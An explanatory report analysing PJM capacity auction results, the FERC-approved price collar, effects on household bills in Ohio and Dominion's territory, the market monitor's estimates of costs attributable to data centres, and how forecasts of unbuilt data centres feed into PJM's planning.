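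Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, compared the actual 2026/2027 auction with a version that leaves out large new loads. Including those loads increased total payments to sellers by 82.1% but increased the capacity bought by only 0.7%. Nearly all the extra money therefore went towards a higher price for capacity that PJM would have bought anyway. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that the monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres.

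When the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day for 2025/2026, PJM also introduced a new way of discounting plants' output, which reduced the capacity that many of them could sell. The starting price was also unusually low. The new price was about nine times the previous year's, but less than twice the highest price between 2018/2019 and 2021/2022, when the main regional price ranged from $76.53 to $164.77.

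### Why new plants respond slowly

High prices should encourage companies to build power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. PJM designed the auction to take place about three years before the delivery year, to give companies time to build. But disputes over market rules delayed several auctions, and PJM has been catching up on a compressed schedule. It held the auction for the 2025/2026 delivery year in July 2024, less than a year before it began. The next three auctions took place about 11, 18 and 23 months ahead, which is still too little time for a developer to see the price and then build a large gas plant before the delivery year.

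Even three years may no longer be enough to bring a new power plant online. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study that found new gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years from applying for a grid connection to reaching an agreement. Planning and permits can take three and a half years or more for conventional plants, and between two and eight years for solar, wind and batteries. PJM has since changed its connection process, which may shorten the wait for an agreement, and 811 projects applied in the first round under the new rules.

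Gas turbines are another bottleneck. Three companies make most of the large ones, and all have long backlogs. They have been cautious about expanding their factories in case demand falls again, so a higher capacity price may pay for a turbine without making one available sooner. Gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt of output, but by early 2026 some estimates for new projects had reached $3,000.

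Developers also have to consider how long the high price will last. Each auction guarantees a price for only one year, while developers need a power plant to earn money for decades. Data-centre demand may turn out lower than forecast, or enough competitors may build plants to bring the price down. PJM and regulators may also change the rules.

Suppliers responded somewhat at first. According to PJM (2025), the auction for 2026/2027 attracted 2,669 MW from new plants and upgrades, the first increase in four auctions, and owners cancelled plans to retire 17 generating units totalling about 1,100 MW. But new plants and upgrades supplied only 774 MW in the auction for 2027/2028 and 525 MW in the one for 2028/2029. At the 2028/2029 price, that 525 MW will earn about $62 million, less than 0.4% of the $16.4 billion total.

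Higher prices have been more useful for keeping old plants open than for getting new ones built. Monitoring Analytics estimated that a typical combined-cycle gas plant, the more efficient kind, needed $149.32 per megawatt-day in 2025 to cover the costs it could avoid by closing. Energy sales pay for some of that, but a capacity price of $28.92 left a large gap, while $269.92 was more than enough on its own. Some of the extra money therefore helps prevent a worse shortage, even when no new plant is built.

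### Results of the five auctions

The next table shows the main regional price, the total value of the capacity sold and the reserve that PJM secured, all from PJM's report on the 2028/2029 auction. Reserve margins compare the plants' full output, before discounts, with forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve margin (target) | Compared with requirement |
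|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | No shortfall |
| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | No shortfall |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | 139 MW above |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,517 MW short |
| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW short |

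(PJM first put the 2027/2028 shortfall at 6,623 MW. The lower figure allows for customers who had agreed to use less power when prices were high.)

Most of the price increase came before the capacity shortage. By 2027/2028, a temporary cap was holding the price almost level, so further growth in demand led to a capacity shortfall instead. PJM's capacity requirement rose by 6,295 MW from the year before, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025), while the capacity it bought rose by only a few hundred MW. About three-quarters of the increase in the requirement came from a higher demand forecast, which PJM attributes largely to large loads. The rest came from a higher reserve target and changes in how PJM discounts plants' output.

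PJM still has a reserve of 14.7% for 2028/2029, so the shortfall against its requirement does not mean it expects blackouts, but the risk of running short is higher than its standard allows. PJM planned a one-time backstop procurement to fill the gap, but delayed it because FERC only partly approved the plan, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026).

When power lines cannot carry enough electricity into an area, PJM adds a local premium to the main regional price. For 2025/2026, this brought the price to $444.26 in the Dominion zone and $466.35 around Baltimore. The premium disappeared the following year, when the whole region reached the price cap. The capacity price in Dominion's zone therefore fell 26% in June 2026, while Ohio's rose 22%.

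Some of the increase in total costs from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion reflects the return of Dominion's zone, which was outside the auction in 2024/2025. The total also differs from what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

### The price collar

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with FERC in December 2024, arguing that the capacity market was producing unjust and unreasonable rates. PJM agreed to a settlement that lowered the maximum price from about $500 per megawatt-day to about $325 and added a minimum of about $175. FERC approved this price collar in April 2025 for the delivery years 2026/2027 and 2027/2028. In April 2026 it extended the collar to 2028/2029 and 2029/2030.

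All three auctions under the collar have ended at the cap, and the small changes in price between them reflect a technical adjustment to it. For the last two auctions, PJM set the cap by taking $256.75 per megawatt-day of a plant's full output and dividing it by the share of that output a typical new gas plant was counted for. That share was 77% in the 2027/2028 auction, giving a cap of $333.44, and 79% in the 2028/2029 auction, giving $325. The 2.5% fall in price was therefore not a sign that supply had improved.

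PJM also simulated the auctions without a collar. The main price would have been $388.57 for 2026/2027, $529.80 for 2027/2028 and $554.72 for 2028/2029. In northern Illinois, where power lines limit imports, the 2028/2029 price would have reached $776.69. That year's auction would have cost $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than it did. PJM assumed that owners would have made the same offers with or without the collar, which may not be true.

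Shapiro's office estimates that the collar saves customers $18 billion over the first two years and $27 billion over the next two. The $27 billion estimate is consistent with PJM's simulation, which gives about half that amount for one year. The $18 billion estimate looks too high, because applying the simulated prices to the capacity PJM bought gives savings of $12 billion to $13 billion for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 together. That is still a large saving, though it assumes that customers would otherwise have paid the full auction price.

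The main objection to a cap is that it discourages the new plants PJM needs. Utility Dive quotes Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, as saying that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable. She warned of an "intervention doom loop", in which low supply raises prices, politicians hold prices down, and investors become less willing to build. PJM makes a similar argument about investors losing confidence in the market.

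The Brattle Group, a consultancy that works for PJM, estimated the capacity payment a new gas plant would need in 2028 on top of its earnings from selling energy. Its lower estimates ranged from under $200 per megawatt-day to just above $350, and its higher ones from nearly $400 to more than $500. A price of $325 could therefore be enough for the cheapest projects but too low for many others. Brattle's estimates are much higher for an investor who expects today's high prices to be temporary.

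The cap excluded very little of the capacity that owners offered for 2028/2029. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the auction bought only 77 MW more, at an extra cost of $13.3 billion. For 2027/2028, owners offered about 810 MW at prices above the cap, and it went unsold. But these figures leave out any plant whose developer gave up before the auction because of the cap.

The collar probably had little effect on new supply in the first few auctions, because waits for permits, turbines and grid connections would have delayed most projects at any price. The objection becomes stronger with each extension, because a developer deciding now whether to build a plant for the 2030s has to consider the chance that regulators will cap prices again.

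The next auction, for 2029/2030, is due on 9 December 2026. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91. Forecast peak demand is 171,916 MW, 3.6% higher than for the previous auction. State consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to delay the auction until it removes data centres from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026). Advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone it. PJM wants to go ahead and says the cap protects customers, according to *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026).

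The cap limits how high the price can go, but removing enough demand from the forecast could bring the price below it, so the forecast still matters to customers while the collar is in force. The present collar does not cover the following auction, for 2030/2031, which PJM plans to hold in May 2027.

### From the auction price to a monthly bill

A household's capacity cost depends on how much power it uses when the whole grid is busiest. Suppose a home draws 2 kW (0.002 MW) at that time. At $28.92 per megawatt-day, its capacity costs about $1.76 a month. At $269.92, it costs about $16.42. The price jump in June 2025 added about $14.66 a month.

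This calculation leaves out reserves and power lost on local wires, which is reasonable for a rough estimate. Reserves make less difference than the 20% target suggests because the auction price is for discounted megawatts. For 2028/2029, PJM needs about 0.94 MW of discounted capacity, including reserves, for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. Using that figure would lower the household's cost by about 6%, while losses on local wires would raise it again.

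The result is close to the estimate of about $16 a month for Ohio in Kunkel (2025), *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices by factor of 10*. By the same method, $16 implies that an average household draws about 2.2 kW at the peak. Ohio homes use an average of about 1.2 kW over the year, so nearly twice that on a hot afternoon is plausible. Kunkel also estimates $18 for western Maryland and $10 for Washington, D.C. A typical household's bill in Washington rose by $21 in June 2025, so capacity explained only about half of the increase there.

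Later auctions changed household costs much less. The rise to $329.17 in June 2026 added about $3.60 a month for the same 2 kW, or 2.5% of an average Ohio bill of $143. PJM expected the new price to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, depending on how suppliers and states passed on the cost. The prices already set for June 2027 and June 2028 would each change the household's cost by less than $1 a month, so the regional capacity price will not be the reason if bills rise sharply in either month.

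The collar will cut the household's capacity cost in 2028/2029 from about $33.75 a month to about $19.77. The saving of about $14 a month is nearly as much as the 2025 price jump added.

### How the price reaches households in Ohio

Suppliers include the cost of capacity in their bids for Ohio's default service. For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month and draws 2 kW at the peak, the June 2025 increase in capacity costs would come to about 1.5 cents per kWh.

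The actual rises that month were about 0.9 cents at AES Ohio and 2.5 cents at Duke Energy Ohio. Both utilities faced the same regional increase in the capacity price, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference between them.

Several things could have widened it. Suppliers may have signed their contracts at different times, with different expectations about gas and capacity prices. A supplier that bids before PJM has set the capacity price also has to allow for the risk of guessing wrong. One utility's customers may also use more of their electricity at peak times than another's, which raises the capacity cost of each kilowatt-hour. Because of these differences, not every household paid an extra $14.66.

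Households also have little chance to reduce this cost. Under a flat default price, a family that turns off its air conditioner on the hottest afternoon of the year saves only the ordinary price of the electricity it didn't use. It does not get a lower capacity charge, even though it has reduced the capacity the grid needs.

### How much reaches Dominion's customers

Dominion's position is different because it buys capacity for its customers and also owns power plants that sell capacity in the same auction. When the price rises, those plants earn more. If regulators credit that income to customers, the customers are exposed to the higher price mainly on the capacity that Dominion's own plants don't supply.

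Suppose a utility needs 20,000 MW of capacity and owns plants that count for 15,000 MW. At $329.17 per megawatt-day, it pays $2.4 billion a year for capacity and earns $1.8 billion from its plants, leaving a net cost of $0.6 billion. Its customers bear only a quarter of the auction cost, but they already pay for the utility's plants.

Dominion's customers also had a different starting point from Ohio's. The company left PJM's main auction for 2022/2023 because a FERC rule could have prevented state-subsidised clean power plants from selling capacity. It covered its customers' needs through a separate arrangement until it returned for 2025/2026. The $28.92 price is therefore not a valid baseline for the change in Dominion's capacity costs, whether it is compared with $269.92 or with the $444.26 price in Dominion's own zone.

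Dominion's 2025 rate request suggests that it wanted to collect about $6 a month from a typical household for capacity. The base-rate increase it sought for 2026 was $6.22 a month higher with purchased capacity included than without it.

At the full auction prices that applied during 2026, a household drawing 2 kW at the peak would have paid an average of about $23 a month for capacity. Dominion's request was only about 27% of that, which is consistent with its plants covering most of its customers' needs. The comparison is approximate, because Dominion's typical household may not draw 2 kW at the peak and regulators later reduced the company's overall request. Still, it suggests that using the full auction price would greatly exaggerate the effect on a Dominion bill.

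That protection weakens as data-centre demand grows. If demand on the utility in the example rises by 2,000 MW and it builds nothing, its capacity shortfall grows from 5,000 MW to 7,000 MW. Its total needs rise by 10%, but its net cost rises by 40%, even if the auction price doesn't change. Dominion could avoid some of that increase by building more plants, but its customers would pay for those plants instead.

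## How much of the capacity cost is due to data centres?

News reports that blame data centres for billions of dollars in capacity costs mostly rely on estimates from one source, Monitoring Analytics, which is PJM's market monitor. After each auction, it reruns the auction with data centres removed from the demand forecast and compares the resulting cost with the actual cost. By this method, data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total.

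### The market monitor's results

The monitor removes existing data centres and those PJM expects to open by the delivery year, but leaves everything else unchanged, including the power plants on offer and their owners' asking prices. In the table below, the result for 2025/2026 comes from RTO Insider, and those for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, emailed Utility Dive the 2028/2029 figure soon after the auction, before the firm had published its full analysis.

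| Delivery year | Actual cost | Cost without data centres | Difference | Share of actual cost | Increase over cost without data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% | 174% |
| 2026/2027 | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 82% |
| 2027/2028 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 66% |
| 2028/2029 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 62% |
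| **Total** | **$63.6 billion** | **$34.2 billion** | **$29.4 billion** | **46%** | **86%** |

(Some rows do not subtract exactly because of rounding.)

The last two columns show the same difference as a share of the actual cost and as an increase over the cost without data centres. In 2027/2028, data centres accounted for 40% of the auction's cost, which was 66% higher than it would have been without them. The two measures are easy to confuse. Utility Dive reported that the same auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, "or 38%", without the price cap, but $9.9 billion is 38% of the higher, uncapped cost. The increase over the actual cost would have been 60%.

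The monitor's estimate of $5.4 billion without data centres, spread over the capacity PJM bought for 2025/2026, comes to about $108 per megawatt-day, compared with nearly $300 in the actual auction once local premiums are included. The $108 figure looks plausible because it is close to $116.30, the average price in all earlier auctions. But it is also almost four times the previous year's main price of $28.92, so capacity would still have become much more expensive in June 2025 without any data centres.

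For an Ohio household that draws 2 kW at the peak, the monitor's shares imply that data centres added about $10 a month to capacity costs in 2025/2026 and $9 in 2026/2027. That is 6% to 7% of an average Ohio bill of $143. Dominion's customers would pay less because the company also earns the higher price on its own power plants.

Data centres also pay part of the extra cost. They made up about 10% of the peak demand PJM forecast for 2027/2028, so at the auction price their share of the $16.4 billion would be roughly $1.7 billion. Other customers would pay $14.7 billion, compared with $9.9 billion if there were no data centres. Other customers therefore bear about $4.8 billion of the $6.5 billion. In 2025/2026, when data centres were a smaller part of demand, other customers' share was about $8.6 billion of the $9.3 billion.

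Those sums assume that everyone pays the full auction price. They also leave out any effect of data centres on energy prices and transmission.

### Why the estimate fell while demand grew

Data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts more than doubled over three auctions, from 7,927 MW for 2025/2026 to 11,993 MW and then 17,071 MW, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over the same auctions, the cost the monitor attributes to data centres fell from $9.3 billion to $6.5 billion.

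The price collar explains much of this. Once the price reaches the cap, extra demand raises the risk of shortages instead of the price. The monitor's dollar figures do not measure that risk.

*Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (Monitoring Analytics, 2025) reran the auction with 5% more peak demand to test how strongly a price cap would limit the effect of new demand. With a cap of $325 per megawatt-day, the capacity cost rose 9.6%, from $14.7 billion to $16.1 billion. Under the higher maximum that PJM had proposed before the collar, it rose 69%, to about $24.8 billion.

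The monitor also estimated that, under PJM's original demand curve, the later auctions would have cost $19.3 billion for 2026/2027 and $26.3 billion for 2027/2028. If the costs without data centres stayed the same as in the table, data centres would account for $10.4 billion and $16.4 billion of those totals. The estimates would then rise from one auction to the next, as expected when data-centre demand is growing.

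The collar's minimum price may also reduce the estimates. In the monitor's simulations without data centres, capacity costs about $182 per megawatt-day for 2026/2027 and roughly $200 in each of the next two auctions. All three figures are fairly close to the minimum of about $175, which suggests the minimum kept simulated prices from falling further in at least part of the region. Without it, the gap between the real and simulated auctions could have been wider.

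The fall from 64% to 38% is a useful measure of what customers pay, because the cap protected them from higher prices. But it doesn't accurately reflect how much strain data centres put on the grid, so it does not mean that they became less important.

### Would the same power plants have been there?

The monitor's simulations keep the supply of power plants fixed. But a lower capacity price would have led some owners to close plants, and the reduced supply would have pushed the price back up. The monitor's estimate therefore probably overstates how much cheaper capacity would have stayed without data centres.

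After the 2025/2026 price jump, owners decided to keep 17 generating units open, which shows that supply responds to price. But those units total only about 1,100 MW, compared with the 7,927 MW of data-centre demand in that auction's forecast. Without data centres, if only those units had closed, there would still have been far more spare capacity than there was.

The response could be much larger over several years. *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring* (2024), given to Pennsylvania lawmakers, estimated that 24,000 MW to 58,000 MW of plants, mainly coal units and gas turbines, were at risk of closing by 2030. About 33,700 MW of that was at risk because the plants were not expected to earn enough. The monitor made this estimate before the full effect of higher capacity prices was clear, and it did not expect every plant at risk to close. The testimony also explained that surplus capacity may be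 expected to retire if it cannot earn enough.

Holding supply fixed is most reasonable for the 2025/2026 auction, because plant owners had little time to change their plans after seeing the price. It is less reasonable for 2028/2029, because by then owners had seen several years of high prices and forecasts of growing demand. Without data centres, some of the plants in the 2028/2029 auction might already have closed.

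The monitor's figures are best read as estimates of the immediate effect of removing data centres from a market that had already prepared for them. They cannot show what capacity would have cost if the data-centre industry had never grown.

### Causes that overlap

The monitor has used the same method to estimate the effect of several PJM rules on the 2025/2026 auction. The results in its first report, from September 2024, show why these estimates cannot simply be added together.

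| PJM rule or practice | Estimated effect on 2025/2026 cost |
|---|---|
| New method of counting plants' capacity | $4.4 billion |
| Leaving out two plants near Baltimore that receive special payments to stay open | $4.3 billion |
| Letting owners of wind, solar, hydro and storage projects stay out of the auction | $4.1 billion |
| Rating gas plants by their summer output, which is lower than their winter output | $2.7 billion or more |

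These effects add up to at least $15.6 billion, more than the auction's entire cost of $14.7 billion. Adding the $9.3 billion for data centres would bring the total to at least $24.9 billion.

As a simplified example, suppose the price is $100 when PJM has at least 2,000 MW of capacity to spare and $300 when it has less. PJM starts with 6,000 MW to spare. New data centres use 3,000 MW of it, and a rule change removes the other 3,000 MW, so the price rises to $300. If only one of these had happened, PJM would still have had 3,000 MW to spare and the price would have stayed at $100. Each therefore accounts for the full $200 increase, and adding the two together gives $400, twice the actual increase.

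The opposite can happen in a shortage. If PJM had started with only 3,000 MW to spare, removing just the data centres or just the rule change would have left the price at $300, so by the same method neither would have had any effect.

The second case resembles the 2027/2028 auction, in which PJM was 6,517 MW short. Removing one 300 MW data centre from the forecast would have left a large shortage and kept the price at the cap, but removing all of them would have saved billions of dollars. Dividing the $6.5 billion by 17,071 MW therefore does not give the cost of each megawatt. Similarly, even if AI were known to account for half of data-centre demand, it would not follow that AI caused half of the estimated cost.

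The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, measured some of the overlap in its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024). In its simulations, changing the last three rules in the table one at a time gave savings that add up to about $11.1 billion, but changing all three together saved only $7.6 billion. The monitor could not include the new counting method in this test because PJM had not calculated the local capacity requirements under the old method.

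### The change in how PJM counts power plants

The new counting method is the main rival explanation for the 2025/2026 price, because PJM introduced it in that auction. Under the old method, PJM counted each plant at less than its full capacity, with a reduction based on how often the plant broke down. The reduction averaged about 5%.

The new method measures how much each type of plant contributes when the grid is most likely to run short. Many of those hours are in winter, when cold weather can disable many gas plants at once. The average reduction rose to about 20%, and some types lost much more. A 100 MW simple-cycle gas turbine, a type used mainly at peak times, counted as 62 MW.

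A bigger reduction also lowers PJM's requirement, which is measured in the same discounted megawatts, so it does not raise the price by itself. But according to the monitor, the new method reduced supply by much more than it reduced the requirement. The monitor estimates that the auction would have cost $9 billion without the new method, instead of $13.5 billion. Both figures ignore limits on moving power between areas, which is why $13.5 billion is lower than the actual $14.7 billion.

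The monitor estimated the effects of data centres and the new method separately. These effects probably overlap, so adding the two estimates to get $13.7 billion probably counts some of the cost twice. Under the old method there would have been more spare capacity, so data centres might have raised the price by less. The new method might also have had a smaller effect without data centres.

PJM's new counting method is a strong explanation for part of the first price jump but a weak one for the shortage that followed. PJM changed the method only once, by the 2025/2026 auction. Its later updates to the values it gave each type of plant had a smaller effect than the growth in demand. Data-centre growth is a better explanation for the shortage, because forecast data-centre demand rose by 9,144 MW between the auctions for 2025/2026 and 2027/2028.

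### PJM's response

In October 2024, PJM responded to the monitor's first report, which estimated only the effect of market rules. The response did not address the later figures for data centres, but it is relevant to them because PJM objected to conclusions drawn from the same method.

PJM (2024) accepted the monitor's simulation results but argued that the monitor had drawn the wrong conclusions from them. It said the monitor had combined a new model of when shortages are likely with a separate change in how each plant is credited. PJM attributed almost all of the price effect to the new model, because nearly every plant on offer found a buyer and dividing the credit differently among them would have had little effect on the price. The new model showed more risk in winter, when plants perform worse, and PJM considered it right to plan for that risk.

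If PJM is correct, the old rules had kept prices low by underestimating the risk of shortages. The new model would still have helped raise the price, but customers would be getting a more reliable grid in return for some of the extra money.

PJM also argued that the rule changes explained less than 20% of the fall in spare capacity since the previous auction. Under the old rules, spare capacity would have dropped from about 16,000 MW to 3,200 MW. The new rules removed about 2,700 MW more.

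This is compatible with the monitor's estimate that the new method accounted for about a third of the cost, because losing 2,700 MW raises the cost far more when only 3,200 MW are left to spare. A cause of a small share of the lost megawatts can therefore account for a large share of the extra cost.

Data centres do not explain all of the other 12,800 MW either. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by only 3,243 MW between the two auctions (PJM, 2024). PJM also raised its reserve target, which added more to the capacity it needed than the growth in demand did. The rest of the fall came from changes in supply and from Dominion's return to the auction.

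The monitor's data-centre estimate is consistent with this. PJM was explaining what had changed since the previous auction, while the monitor's calculation removes every data centre, including those that had been running for years. Its estimate would therefore be large even if no data centre had opened that year.

PJM made other objections to the monitor's first report:

- **Plants that stayed out of the auction.** The monitor described this as withholding supply to raise prices. PJM wanted evidence, since an owner with only one plant gains nothing from a higher price if that plant stays out. Some owners may have thought the penalties for failing to deliver were too great a risk.
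- **Gas plants' winter output.** PJM agreed that these plants could supply more in winter, but said the monitor had not checked whether power lines could carry it.
- **The two plants near Baltimore.** Their contracts required them to run only in limited circumstances, so PJM did not think they should count like other plants. It also pointed out that the monitor had recently taken a different position.

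PJM then ran its own simulation of the 2025/2026 auction, using changes that the monitor had recommended in 2023. These included no longer counting as supply either imports or customers' promises to use less electricity. PJM estimated that the auction would have cost $20.8 billion with these changes. In the monitor's simulations of its newer recommendations, the cost was between $6.7 billion and $12 billion.

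PJM presented the contrast as a problem for the monitor's credibility. The contrast also shows that the real auction can look expensive or cheap depending on which counterfactual rules it is compared with. The data-centre estimate is less open to this criticism because it changes only the demand forecast and keeps PJM's actual rules.

The monitor has also changed its emphasis. In August 2024 it wrote that the extreme prices were "not primarily a result of the fundamentals", meaning supply and demand, and put much of the blame on market rules. By June 2025 it was describing capacity market conditions as "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers", according to the American Public Power Association.

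The later description fits the later auctions better than it fits the first one. For 2025/2026, the monitor's own figures show that the price would have risen sharply even without data centres and that different rules would have saved billions. "Primary reason", another phrase from the June 2025 report, is easier to defend than "almost entirely".

PJM's view has also moved closer to the monitor's. It told Utility Dive that its demand forecast for 2027/2028 had risen by 5,250 MW, almost entirely because of data centres. Its report on the shortfall in the auction for that period blamed a surge in data-centre demand and global supply-chain problems. The main disagreement is now over what to do about data centres rather than whether they raised the price.

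### Generators and technology companies

Companies that build and own power plants tend to say high prices are a sign that the market is working. An industry statement in pv magazine USA's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal* said the 2026/2027 price showed an urgent need for new supply, after years of "artificially low prices" that had discouraged construction. It called for policies to encourage investment and warned against further political intervention.

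This is a fair objection to comparing today's prices with $28.92, which was too low to keep many plants open. It is weaker against the monitor's estimate, which compares the actual 2026/2027 price of $329.17 with a price of about $182, well above the average for earlier auctions. Generators also have an interest in the outcome because they receive the extra money.

The monitor rejects the idea that the results are "simply just a reflection of supply and demand". It argues that ordinary demand growth did not create the shortage, and that data-centre growth is so large and uncertain that it needs separate treatment. But this is partly an argument about policy, because supply and demand also covers sudden increases in demand, and a market can respond to them as designed and still produce a result that regulators consider unfair.

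In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres' energy needs. Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because even if they paid for their own capacity, their demand would still raise the auction price for everyone else.

The E3 study, which the Data Center Coalition paid for, emphasises other causes of higher rates, such as inflation and gas prices. Those causes do less to explain why the price of capacity from mostly existing plants rose so steeply in one auction.

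### Causing an increase and being responsible for it

The monitor could run the same simulation for any large group of customers. Four million homes that each draw 2 kW at the peak need 8,000 MW, about as much as all the data centres in the 2025/2026 forecast. Removing those homes would lower the price by a broadly similar amount, though their location would make some difference, so the monitor could attribute billions of dollars to households in the same way.

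A megawatt of demand from a data centre has the same effect on the grid as a megawatt from air conditioning. The usual argument for singling out data centres is therefore that their demand is growing much faster than other demand.

PJM's forecasts support that argument. Between the 2025/2026 and 2027/2028 auctions, forecast peak demand rose by roughly 10,700 MW, and data centres accounted for about 85% of the increase. If data centres had not grown and other customers' demand had been the same, PJM would have had far more spare capacity. Data centres are not the only reason for the shortage, however, because supply also failed to keep up. Data-centre companies do not control how quickly PJM connects new plants or how long turbines take to arrive.

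Whether growth should determine who pays is a question of fairness, which cannot be settled by simulation. Utilities normally charge new customers the same rates as existing ones. A family that moves into a new house in Columbus adds to demand but pays the same rate for power as its neighbours. Another view is that newcomers should pay for whatever the grid needs to serve them, because existing customers have a prior claim to existing plants. On that view, a data centre that opened in northern Virginia fifteen years ago would have an earlier claim than many of the households around it.

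A better reason to treat large data centres differently is that one company's decision to build can add hundreds of megawatts of demand, and a company of that size can arrange for a new power plant or agree to cut its use during shortages. Households cannot do either on that scale. Making data centres pay the full cost of the capacity they make necessary would also give their owners more reason to build where power is plentiful or to use less when demand peaks.

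Lahvis and colleagues, in their report for New Jersey's regulator, similarly describe data centres as the main source of the current danger of shortages, although they also blame obstacles to new supply. They therefore recommend reforms that make data centres bear the costs and risks of serving them.

The monitor's estimates of the costs caused by data centres include every data centre, old and new. But its June 2026 plan would have let those already running on 1 June 2026 stay in the regular auction with other customers (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Only later ones would have had to bring their own new supply, buy it in a separate auction or accept being cut off first in a shortage. Households would therefore have kept sharing the cost of existing data centres' effect on the price.

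## How do forecasts of unbuilt data centres affect prices and grid plans?

PJM buys capacity before the delivery year begins, so customers pay for the demand it expects as well as the demand that already exists. Utility Dive reported that the market monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the 2027/2028 auction to data centres, about $6.2 billion of which was for those that did not yet exist. If some of them open late or not at all, customers will still pay the auction price. PJM also uses its forecasts to plan power lines that will last for decades.

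### From a developer's request to PJM's forecast

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. The utility studies whether its network can supply that much power, and the developer signs agreements as the project becomes more certain. Each July, PJM asks utilities about large new loads that its own models would miss. The utilities reply in September, and PJM reviews their figures in the autumn and publishes the new forecast in January (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). A FirstEnergy submission in the records of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission covers 34 data centres, seven industrial projects and a stadium, in zones across six states, including Ohio.

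For the 2026 forecast, PJM sorted these projects into "firm" and "non-firm". A firm project generally had a signed commitment to take electricity or to pay for construction, and only firm projects could affect the capacity auction. PJM also assumed that a data centre would use 70% of the capacity it had requested, unless the utility had evidence for another figure. It assumed that reaching that level would take at least three years. For most utilities, it ignored non-firm projects before 2030 and counted them at half their size after that. It then reduced many of these projects' counted size further to fit national forecasts.

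If a developer requests 300 MW for a firm project, PJM counts 210 MW in its forecast, phased in over at least three years. If the project is non-firm, PJM counts nothing before 2030 and at most 105 MW from then on.

PJM published these rules in July 2025. The auction for 2027/2028, held five months later, still used PJM's January 2025 forecast, which predated the stricter test.

National forecasts are only a loose check on PJM's estimate because they vary widely. PJM judged that data-centre demand in its region, which had about 40% of US data centres in 2025, could plausibly grow by up to 30 GW by 2030. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy that PJM hired to review its method, found forecasts for US data centres in 2030 that ranged from 16 GW to 132 GW.

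The finished forecast has two main uses. The expected peak for the delivery year helps set how much capacity PJM buys, and the expected peak about five years ahead guides its transmission plan.

Very large projects can also prompt their own transmission studies. In October 2026 PJM planned to study a SoftBank project in Ohio with roughly 10 GW of data centres, 10.2 GW of gas plants and new 765-kilovolt lines (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). Its data centres would use more power than all those PJM had metered data for in July 2025 combined. The gas plants' planned capacity would cover this demand, but if the data centres opened first, the rest of the grid would have to supply them.

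### How one project can count twice

A developer may apply in several places before choosing a site. Suppose a company wants one 300 MW data centre and applies to utilities in Columbus, Dayton and northern Virginia. Each utility has a genuine application and may not know about the other two. If all three report it to PJM, the requests for that one data centre total 900 MW.

PJM's test for firm projects should catch most of these duplicates, because few developers would make binding commitments at three sites to use one. The discount for non-firm projects is less effective. After the 70% and 50% adjustments, the three requests still add up to 315 MW, more than the 210 MW PJM would expect the one data centre to use.

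Forecasts can also count demand twice when there are no duplicate applications. PJM's models already include industrial growth tied to the economy, so adding a new factory separately could count that growth twice. For this reason, PJM rejected Duke's request to add manufacturing demand and left out industrial projects in the AEP and FirstEnergy zones. Existing data centres pose a similar problem because their demand is already in the historical data. PJM (2026) therefore separates their demand from the rest of the historical data, then adds back a forecast for all data centres.

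*Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments* (Bobbio, 2026) reports that PJM's board called in 2026 for more work on duplicate requests, and for state reviews, outside reviews and greater transparency. According to *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (Mooney, 2026), the form utilities submit now has entries for state review and for existing and planned loads. Charles River Associates is preparing its own forecast of data-centre demand for 2027 to 2047, with estimates of its uncertainty.

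### The 61% and the 4%

Forecasts of unbuilt data centres raised capacity prices by 61% in the 2027/2028 auction, while "existing and committed" data centres raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The association, whose members include large electricity users, summarised the market monitor's January 2026 analysis.

The two percentages appear to have different baselines. Monitoring Analytics estimates that existing and unbuilt data centres together raised the cost of the auction by 65.5%, compared with having no data centres. The auction would have cost about $10.2 billion without the unbuilt ones, which added $6.2 billion, or 61%. The 4% seems to be 65.5% minus 61%, but existing data centres raised the cost from $9.9 billion to about $10.2 billion, which is roughly 3%.

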